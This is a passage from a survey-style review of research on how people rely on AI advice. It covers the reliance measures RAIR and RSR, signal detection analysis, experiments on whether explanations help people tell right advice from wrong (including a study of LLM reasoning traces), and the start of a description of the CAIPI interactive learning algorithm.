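$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to correct advice}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct answers kept}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong}}$$

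RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both.

| Measure | Cautious radiologist | Accepting radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Agreement rate | 79 of 100 = 79% | 93 of 100 = 93% |
| Switch rate | 9 of 30 = 30% | 23 of 30 = 77% |
| Overreliance | 11 of 20 = 55% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| Underreliance | 12 of 80 = 15% | 5 of 80 = 6% |
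| RAIR | 8 of 20 = 40% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| RSR | 9 of 10 = 90% | 2 of 10 = 20% |

The radiologists are equally accurate but make different mistakes. The cautious one rejects a lot of good advice, and the accepting one changes her correct answers to match the classifier's wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme example with a model that is right 70% of the time. Someone who accepts 30% of its advice, all of it correct, ends up with 60% accuracy, and so does someone who accepts 90% and rejects only correct advice.

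Either ratio can mislead when reported alone. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. Combining the two sides of appropriate reliance into a single number obscures which kind of mistake people make. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers combine them into a sum or a ratio, while others report them separately.

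RAIR and RSR also require people to answer before seeing the AI's output, which they often don't do outside experiments. A radiologist, for example, may see the film and the classifier's output together. Asking her to answer first makes the measurement possible, but Schoeffer and colleagues warn that it may also make her cling to that answer.

### Three views of the same decisions

Researchers disagree about which of these decisions count as appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found three views.

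Ten studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. On this view, accepting wrong advice is overreliance even if the person would have made the same mistake alone, so the 10 films on which both the radiologist and the classifier were wrong count against her. Another ten studies took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes those films. The remaining two took the dominance view, introduced by Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The classifier's advice corrected 8 of the cautious radiologist's answers and made 1 wrong. For the accepting radiologist, it corrected 15 and made 8 wrong. Each gained 7 correct answers overall, but the advice misled the accepting radiologist much more often.

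The terms also conflict. Giving up a wrong answer for correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. A single term can also have several formulas. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the number of times a person gives up a correct first answer for wrong advice, divided by all initial disagreements. By that formula, the cautious radiologist's overreliance is 1 in 30, or 3%, instead of 55%.

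This makes it hard to interpret the review's findings about attempts to improve reliance. Seven studies found a positive effect, five found a negative effect and six found no clear effect. Suppose highlights made the cautious radiologist behave like the accepting one. A researcher would report a large benefit if they measured RAIR, serious harm if they measured overreliance, and no effect if they measured accuracy. Some of the disagreement in the literature may therefore come from the choice of measure, although tasks and participants differ too.

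In 20 of the 22 studies, participants were novices, mostly crowd workers, and nearly half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI instead of building one. Most importantly for interactive learning, Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely tracked people's reliance on a system as it changes, or let people contest and alter its advice.

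### Telling cases apart, or just accepting more

A person can raise RAIR simply by accepting more advice, without getting any better at recognising when it is right. Signal detection theory separates the two. It describes how people pick out a signal from noise, and for advice, the signal is that the advice is correct. The hit rate $H$ is then the share of correct advice that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. If we count only disagreements, $H$ equals RAIR and $F$ equals $1 - \text{RSR}$. The two quantities of interest are

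$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[Z(H) + Z(F)\bigr]$$

where $Z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero for someone who can't. The criterion, $c$, measures how much it takes to persuade them. It is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

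For the cautious radiologist, $H$ is 0.40 and $F$ is 0.10, so $d'$ is 1.03 and $c$ is 0.77. For the accepting radiologist, $H$ is 0.75 and $F$ is 0.80, so $d'$ is −0.17 and $c$ is −0.76. The accepting radiologist can't tell right advice from wrong at all, and matches her colleague's accuracy only because the classifier is usually right. Following it every time would have raised her accuracy to 80%. The cautious radiologist can distinguish right advice from wrong, but her reluctance to accept advice keeps her from making full use of that ability. Under the theory's usual assumptions, she could reach about 82% by accepting much more advice, without becoming any better at judging it.

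These estimates are imprecise because each radiologist saw only ten cases in which her own answer was right and the advice was wrong. If a radiologist had kept all ten correct answers, $Z(F)$ would have been infinite. Researchers handle this by using more cases, small corrections, or measures that don't assume a normal curve, such as the one in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025).

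*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, from medical diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct advice that contradicted their first answer in 34% of cases, and kept a correct first answer against wrong advice in 80%. Those averages give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so people were poor at judging advice and reluctant to take it. The 80% mostly reflects people sticking to their first answer, though on its own it might be mistaken for skill at catching errors.

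Measuring acceptance of correct and wrong advice separately is also useful for judging explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but their effect on acceptance did not differ between correct and wrong advice, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling the two apart.

Researchers can also choose a different signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), the signal was in the task itself. The 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some got GPT-4 recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without explanations, while others could only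 explore the evidence or had no help.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme. The criterion, or threshold for reporting a theme, was about 1.16 for people without help, and recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. The participants were still reluctant to report themes, though, so whether the shift was harmful depends on whether a false report is worse than a missed theme. In a search for criminal suspects, which inspired the task, a lower threshold means more false accusations.

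### What a perfectly rational reader would do

All of these measures score a decision by how it turned out. Suppose the radiologist has good reason to think that the classifier has a 95% chance of being right about a film, so she follows it. If it turns out to be wrong, the usual measure counts her decision as overreliance, even though she made the best choice she could. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who sees the same film and the same two answers, knows how often each is right on films like this one, and must choose one.

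For the two radiologists, suppose 18 of the 30 disputed films are sharp and 12 are blurred. The classifier is right on 17 of the sharp films but only 3 of the blurred ones, so a rational reader would follow it on sharp films and overrule it on blurred ones. Counting the 60 films that everyone got right, her accuracy would be $R = 86\%$. Without looking at individual films, she could score at most 80%, by always following the classifier. The difference, $\Delta = 6$ points, is the most that a person's judgment can add.

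Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the chance that she goes with the model when the two disagree. This is the switch rate. They then work out $R^m$, the accuracy of a rational reader who has to accept the same share of advice as the real person but may choose which advice to accept. With $B$ for the person's actual accuracy, the shortfall splits into two parts:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

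| | Cautious radiologist | Accepting radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (60% would be best) | 30% | 77% |
| Best accuracy at that level, $R^m$ | 78% | 83.5% |
| Actual accuracy, $B$ | 77% | 77% |
| Reliance loss | 8/6 = 1.33 | 2.5/6 = 0.42 |
| Discrimination loss | 1/6 = 0.17 | 6.5/6 = 1.08 |

Both radiologists fall 9 points short of the rational reader, but for different reasons. The cautious radiologist mostly needs to accept more advice, and telling her how accurate the classifier is might be enough. The accepting radiologist needs to learn that the classifier fails on blurred films. By the usual measures, the cautious radiologist would seem to accept too much advice, because her overreliance (55%) is much higher than her underreliance (15%), yet she accepts advice half as often as she should.

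Guo and colleagues found a similar contradiction in real data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with a model's help. People accepted the model's advice somewhat too often, and Bansal's team had suspected that this overreliance explained why explanations brought no benefit. The new analysis showed that overreliance reduced performance very little, and that most of the loss came from misjudging which advice to accept. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where a model is likely to succeed or fail, instead of only describing how it decides.

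The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues in effect gave the rational reader the right answer in each case, which may exaggerate how much people could have gained. They report that a more conservative estimate, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

A more serious limitation for judging explanations is that the rational reader already knows how the model's answers relate to the truth. An explanation can't tell her anything new, so it can only help imperfect readers. But at the third hospital, even a perfectly rational radiologist wouldn't know how often the classifier was right, so a faithful highlight on the metal marker would give her new information. On a benchmark built from the two old hospitals' films, following the classifier would count as rational, but that wouldn't show whether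 she should follow it anywhere else.

### Changing the model, then the explanation

Good decisions on one set of films don't show what caused a person's trust. To find out whether the model's actual quality caused it, Jacovi and colleagues propose changing that quality:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Make the model itself better or worse, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right.
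3. Measure trust again.

The more people's trust changes when the model changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose researchers secretly damage a classifier, and average trust in it falls from 5.2 to 3.1 on a seven-point scale. In a comparison group whose classifier stays the same, trust drifts from 5.2 to 4.9. The damage therefore accounts for 1.8 points of the fall. The comparison group is needed because people's trust may change as they get tired or used to a task. Participants also need a chance to notice the damage, through the outputs, feedback or an explanation, since otherwise their trust can't respond to it. Stated trust doesn't always match behaviour, so researchers should measure both, including how often participants accept right and wrong advice.

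Jacovi and colleagues also discuss asking people to predict the model's outputs, but only as an indirect sign of trust, because someone can predict a model perfectly without trusting it.

This protocol shows whether trust changes with the model, but not whether the explanation contributes to that change. To test that, researchers also have to vary the explanation while keeping the model fixed. Pairing a sound classifier and a flawed one with both faithful and unfaithful highlights gives four groups to compare.

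| What trust responds to | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The model's quality, whatever the explanation | People judge by results. Their trust is warranted, but the explanations add nothing. |
| The explanation's quality, whatever the model | People treat a good explanation as proof of a good model, and would trust a bad one that explained itself well. |
| The model's quality, but only when explanations are faithful | The explanations carry the information. This is the best evidence that they produce justified trust. |
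| Both, independently | People judge partly by results, but a sound model with poor explanations loses trust that it deserves. |
| Neither | Trust comes from something else, such as the interface, or people had no chance to notice the changes. |

The experiment with offensive tweets by Papenmeier and colleagues came close to this design. Its results mostly fit the top row, since trust depended far more on the classifier's accuracy than on the highlights. In their bail study, Lakkaraju and Bastani changed only the explanation, and trust differed hugely. That rules out the top and bottom rows for those law students, but doesn't show which of the other three applies. Lai and Tan also kept the model fixed, in an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. People accepted the model's labels more often with a random heatmap than with no explanation, and more often still with a real one. The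 random heatmaps contained no information about the model, so at least some of the extra acceptance was unwarranted.

Experimenters can vary a model's quality more easily than an explanation's, because an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility tend to change together. For the flawed classifier, the faithful highlight on the corner looks less medically plausible than an unfaithful one on the lung. If people's trust falls when they see the corner highlight, they may have understood the flaw, or they may just dislike odd-looking highlights. Experimenters can try to distinguish these reactions by showing the same highlight with the sound classifier, where it is false. People who respond only to appearances will distrust both classifiers equally, but so will people who understand the highlight and believe it, unless they can also check the classifier's outputs on films without a marker.

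Researchers can also vary the quality of explanations from case to case. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues, who record whether each explanation is correct in addition to whether the advice is correct. With enough cases of each combination, researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR separately for correct and incorrect explanations and see whether incorrect ones lead people to reject correct advice or accept wrong advice.

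## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In pooled results from experiments, explanations are associated with slightly more trust and slightly more accurate decisions on average. Neither average shows whether people get better at judging which advice to accept. When experiments measured responses to right and wrong advice separately, explanations often made people accept more of both.

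### Two meta-analyses

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, searched three databases for studies from 2017 to 2024. Of the 1,305 records they found, they kept the 90 studies that reported the statistics they needed. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared is 0.04). Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is more accurate, because a moderate correlation is 0.3 or more by the cut-offs they cite.

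The studies' results also varied a lot, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. In one study that Atf and Lewis describe, residents of a district of Vienna helped create a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to change the residents' opinion of the tool. They trusted it mostly because they believed researchers had built it, not a for-profit company.

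Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the correlation is mainly about the trust people report. It also doesn't establish causation. If participants rate both how understandable a system is and how much they trust it, a good general impression of the system can raise both ratings.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analyzes people's decisions in 33 studies of classification tasks, in which every answer is either right or wrong. People who got a model's advice with an explanation did better than people who got no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got advice without an explanation, so nearly all of the benefit came from the advice. If participants' accuracy typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations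 would be less than one percentage point.

Even the pooled gain of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based partly on whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and reported all their results. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

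Large effects in opposite directions don't seem to be the main reason the average is close to zero. When Haag removed five unusual results, the pooled gain hardly changed and the remaining results varied only a little more than they would by chance. The gain also didn't differ significantly between kinds of explanation. It was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, such as highlights, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output.

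### More trust without better judgment

Trust in a model is justified only if it depends on how good the model is. Atf and Lewis's correlation between explanations and trust doesn't measure this, and it could arise even if people trusted any model that came with a chart. Haag analysed accuracy, which is closer to what we want to know, but accuracy can rise without any improvement in people's judgment.

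To see why, let $p$ be the share of the advice that is right, with $H$ and $F$ still the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept. If a task has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so

$$\text{accuracy} = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

Suppose explanations make people more willing to accept advice of any kind, so that $H$ rises from 70% to 80% and $F$ from 50% to 60%. The effect on accuracy depends on the model:

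| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 52% |

The gap between $H$ and $F$ is 20 points throughout, and people have only become more willing to say yes. A researcher would report that the explanations helped if they were tested with the first model, but that they did harm if they were tested with the third.

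Many early experiments resembled the first row of this table. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every one, the model alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, which asked people to guess incomes, the figures were 65%, 73% and 75%. Bansal and colleagues argue that explanations should instead help achieve complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone.

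### Persuasive whether right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, using cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with a model that was right 84% of the time. Others answered law school admission questions with a model that was right 65% of the time. Each condition of each task had around 100 participants. Those who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn the bonus by copying the model.

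Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the model was, and some saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could be LIME highlights of words that supported the model's answer, or highlights for both answers in different colours. For the law questions, the researchers found no software that could produce reasonable explanations, so one of them wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones.

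With the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time with the model's advice and confidence score, which beat the model's own 84%. When they also saw highlights for the model's answer, they were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing the confidence score alone in any of the three tasks, and neither did highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand.

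For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left no overall effect. The explanation made people more likely to accept the model's answer in both cases.

Even a faithful explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, as an example from Fok and Weld shows. A film review begins by praising the special effects and the theme, then criticizes the weak characters and finally calls the film terrible. A model labels the review positive and highlights the praise that led to that label. The praise is in the review, and it is a sensible reason to call a review positive, so a reader who looks only at the highlights will agree with the model. Checking the label requires reading the entire review, which is the task the model was meant to help with.

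Bansal and colleagues tried to get people to agree less often with the model when it was unsure, by highlighting evidence for both answers in those cases. People did agree with it less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the model more improves accuracy only if people mostly doubt its wrong answers.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, as the path drawn through their maze does. Highlights can also do this. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted reference work that says so, a reader can verify the answer from that sentence. The highlighted praise in the film review doesn't make this possible. Since the same kind of explanation can help people verify an answer in one case and not in another, it isn't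 surprising that Haag found no clear difference between kinds of explanation.

Small changes to a task can also make an explanation much less useful. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. A path to the recommended exit no longer helps much, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each exit.

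If people can check answers reliably, even a very bad model is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels pictures with 80% accuracy alone and then gets help from a model that is right 10% of the time. If the model's explanations always reveal whether it is right, the person can accept its correct labels and label the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$.

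The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies as evidence. In five of them, the explanation made it possible to verify the answer, and people and model together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, people and model together did not outperform the better of the two. In the remaining three they did, even without explanations.

This pattern is neat, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the studies had reported their results. The classification evidently isn't straightforward. Fok and Weld count a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber among the five successes, but an earlier paper they co-wrote with Bansal and colleagues listed it among the studies that did not achieve complementary performance.

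A better test is to vary how hard it is to check an AI's answer and see what people do. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies that did this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system recommended the right exit for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% people got right alone in a pilot. Some participants saw only the recommended exit, while others also saw the path to it. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

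For small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. For large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted wrong exits less often and were more accurate overall. This is because solving a small maze is almost as easy as checking a path through it, while checking a path through a large maze takes much less work than solving it.

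In another study, the researchers described the path in words (such as "left, up, right") instead of drawing it. The words contained the same information, but people who read them accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation. Only the effort of using the explanation had changed, so this is strong evidence that effort matters.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, a person checks when

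$$q\,b > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is wrong, $b$ is the value of correcting it, and $c$ is the effort of checking. If the advice is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer pays 1 cent, it is worth only a fifth of a cent. The researchers paid people these two amounts in different halves of one study, and people accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher. Some of the overreliance in badly paid experiments may therefore be a reasonable way to save effort, and experts with more at stake might check more. A radiologist who is forty films behind has a lot at stake too, but for her $c$ is also high.

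Mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. A written argument for a wrong diagnosis has no comparably visible sign that it is wrong.

### Making people think first

People don't always check an AI system's answers, even when checking is easy. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one that had fewer but a similar flavour. A simulated AI system listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For about a quarter of the meals, the system failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. This error was visible in the explanation. The list for a plate of chicken and rice, for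 example, would have left out the rice.

When the system made this mistake, people who immediately saw its suggestions chose the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help with the same meals. People could have caught most of these errors by quickly comparing the list with the photograph, but few seem to have done so.

The researchers also tested three ways of making people think, which they call cognitive forcing. One group had to answer before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. When the system was wrong, people in these three groups accepted its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestions immediately. The three groups chose the right ingredient to remove in 27% of these cases, a big improvement on 8% but still much worse than having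 no AI system.

Across all meals, people in the forcing groups chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the suggestions immediately. These averages imply that on meals the system got right, the forcing groups were right roughly 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. The forcing groups did about 19 points better when the advice was wrong and about 5 points worse when it was right, but right advice was three times as common, so the two differences nearly cancelled out. Unlike the people in the earlier example, who accepted more advice without judging it better, the forcing groups were better at telling right advice from wrong, even though their overall accuracy was barely higher.

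Everyone who got advice in this experiment also got explanations, so the results don't show how much the explanations contributed. Trust ratings can be misleading, since people who said they trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Having people answer first is the easiest of the three methods to build into an interactive system, but it doesn't reliably help. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI system also made a prediction for each student, and four of its predictions were wrong. About half the participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Whether or not they had to answer first, about half also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

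Having to answer before seeing the AI system's prediction raised people's odds of accepting a wrong prediction by nearly 60%. The explanations had no significant effect on those odds. Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI system's. Those who had to answer first had been right 67% of the time before they saw its predictions.

Several differences may explain why the two experiments had conflicting results. Spillner and colleagues' explanations listed only facts that favoured the prediction, so they couldn't reveal a mistake as a missing ingredient could. Their participants got the same pay however well they did. All of them also saw the same four wrong predictions, so something unusual about the students in those cases could have affected the result. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between their three forcing methods, but they drew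 their main conclusion from all three combined. Spillner and colleagues also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who had to answer first agreed with an AI system less often. The effect of answering first probably depends on the task and on what people see afterwards.

The order also changed how explanations affected trust ratings. When people answered first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. When they saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. This complicates mixed-initiative systems, which combine both orders. The radiologist may open one film and form her own opinion of it, then turn to another because the classifier flagged it. The same explanation could affect her trust differently in the two cases.

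### Explanations written by language models

Language models make the problem of persuasion worse because they write fluent arguments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) first asked people to think aloud while reading a model's responses, to learn what affected how much they relied on them. They then measured the effects of these factors. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, including wrong ones.

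Two features had better effects. When a response included clickable sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Noticing inconsistencies in an explanation could also make people less likely to accept wrong answers. Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument, because a source gives people a way to check the answer, and an inconsistency is a warning they can notice even if they don't know the subject. For example, they can see that something is wrong when a calculation ends in 17 but the answer given is 19.

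Palod and colleagues studied how people judge answers they can't check. They gave high school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but the researchers expected that most couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

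There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- R1's reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace by another model
- an argument for the answer, which a third model wrote afterwards
- arguments for and against the answer

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% |
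| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues say in their abstract that two-sided arguments were the only explanations that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also say that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct.

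These figures don't support either claim about traces. People who read traces judged the answers correctly exactly as often as people who read two-sided arguments, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was just as wide. Sensitivity ($d'$) was also similar, at 0.57 for traces and 0.54 for two-sided arguments, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with a trace and 54.2% without one, so traces didn't make them accept more wrong answers.

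People who saw two-sided arguments, summaries or traces accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, though only barely with traces. The paper describes two-sided arguments as the only condition with both improvements, which doesn't match these results. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points, and it raised acceptance of right ones by 13.6 points.

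Palod and colleagues' own measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was also worst for people who saw only the answer, without an explanation. It was 47.3% for them and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the other groups.

All of these differences may be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two groups' gaps would be about ±19 points, and the gap for traces was only 14.8 points wider than the gap for the answer alone. The main text reports no significance tests. The experiment therefore can't establish that any of the explanations helped, let alone that only one did.

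People who read both sides seem to have been more cautious than people who read traces. They accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, while people who read traces accepted 64.5%. Whether traces or two-sided arguments are better depends on which mistake is worse. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people with traces would reject 25 right ones and accept 54 wrong ones, and people with both sides would reject about 32 right ones and accept about 47 wrong ones. Both groups would make 79 mistakes. But if accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm would be 187 with traces and 173 with two-sided arguments.

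The value of an explanation also depends on how accurate the model is. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong. If 90% had been right, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, those shown traces would have judged 72% of answers correctly and those shown two-sided arguments 66%. People who accepted every answer would have been right 90% of the time. Two-sided arguments are therefore most worth using when a model is often wrong or its mistakes are serious.

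The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, even though another model had written the arguments afterwards. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 35.6% of those whose traces they didn't, but they judged correctly whether the answer was right less often in the first group (55.8%) than in the second (66.7%). Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a muddled trace may give readers a useful warning even if they can't verify the answer. If so, Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only through verification is a little too strong.

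### When explanations have helped

Fok and Weld point out that people need some knowledge of a task to check an answer. A reader of a prostate scan, for example, has to know where the prostate is and that a dark area may be a tumour. But people who already know the answer don't need an explanation. So we might expect explanations to help most when people know enough to check an answer but not enough to find it easily.

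Palod and colleagues' results fit this only loosely. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or couldn't solve the problem.

| Share of correct judgments | Knew it | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided argument | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
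| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone. Those who thought they might solve the problem did best with arguments on both sides. People who couldn't solve it also did better with explanations, and best with traces. These groups are smaller than those in the main comparison, so their results are even less certain. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they knew more about university studies said they trusted the AI system more, but they didn't rely on it any differently.

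Readers also have to be willing to make the effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much people enjoy thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI system had missed the main ingredient, forcing people to think raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among those who scored high and from 3% to 6% among those who scored low. The smaller rise could be due to chance. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the trait to affect how much people benefited from a drawn path through a large maze, but found no sign that it did.

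Explanations have helped most clearly when they made errors easy to see. In one version of the maze task, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The study was small and exploratory. A method like this would also rarely be available in practice, because software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could look for a different path instead of showing the wrong one.

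People can also spot errors easily because they are good at the task. Book reviews were an exception to the general pattern in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. When the model was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its answer were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the reviews the model got wrong were easy enough for most people to judge correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after seeing a few obvious mistakes, people relied on the model less, however convincing its explanations were.

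For the radiologist, a highlight on the corner of a film makes a flaw in the classifier easy to see but saves her no time, because she still has to read the film herself. A highlight on a cloudy lung patch can save time by showing her where to look first. But if the classifier's output is "no pneumonia", she has to search the film whatever is highlighted, because the classifier may have missed a cloudy patch.

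## What happens to trust when people correct the model through its explanations?

A radiologist who sees the corner of a film highlighted can distrust the classifier, and in an interactive system she can also tell it to stop using the corner. EluciDebug let people make such corrections by changing the importance of words directly, but a neural network has no readable list of weights to edit, so it needs another method. Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed one in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* and called the general approach explanatory interactive learning. They expected it to affect trust as well as accuracy, because people who watch a model's explanations over many rounds can see whether it eventually learns the right reasons.

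### How CAIPI works

Teso and Kersting's algorithm, CAIPI, adds explanations and corrections to active learning. (They named it after the caipirinha, which contains limes, because it uses LIME.) It trains a first model on a few labelled cases and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a case from a pool of unlabelled ones, usually one on which the model is uncertain.
2. Predict its label.
3. Explain the prediction, with LIME or any other method that explains single predictions.
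4. Show the person the case, the prediction and the explanation, and receive the right label and, if necessary, a correction of the explanation.
5. Turn the correction into counterexamples, which are altered copies of the case.
6. Add the case and the counterexamples to the labelled data.
7. Retrain the model.

The loop ends when the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the person only supplies the right label. The new case is a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons. The person then gives an explanation correction, which lists the highlighted parts that shouldn't matter. If $w_j$ is the weight that LIME gives to part $j$, the correction is

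$$\mathcal{C} = \{\,j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the person considers part } j \text{ irrelevant}\,\}$$

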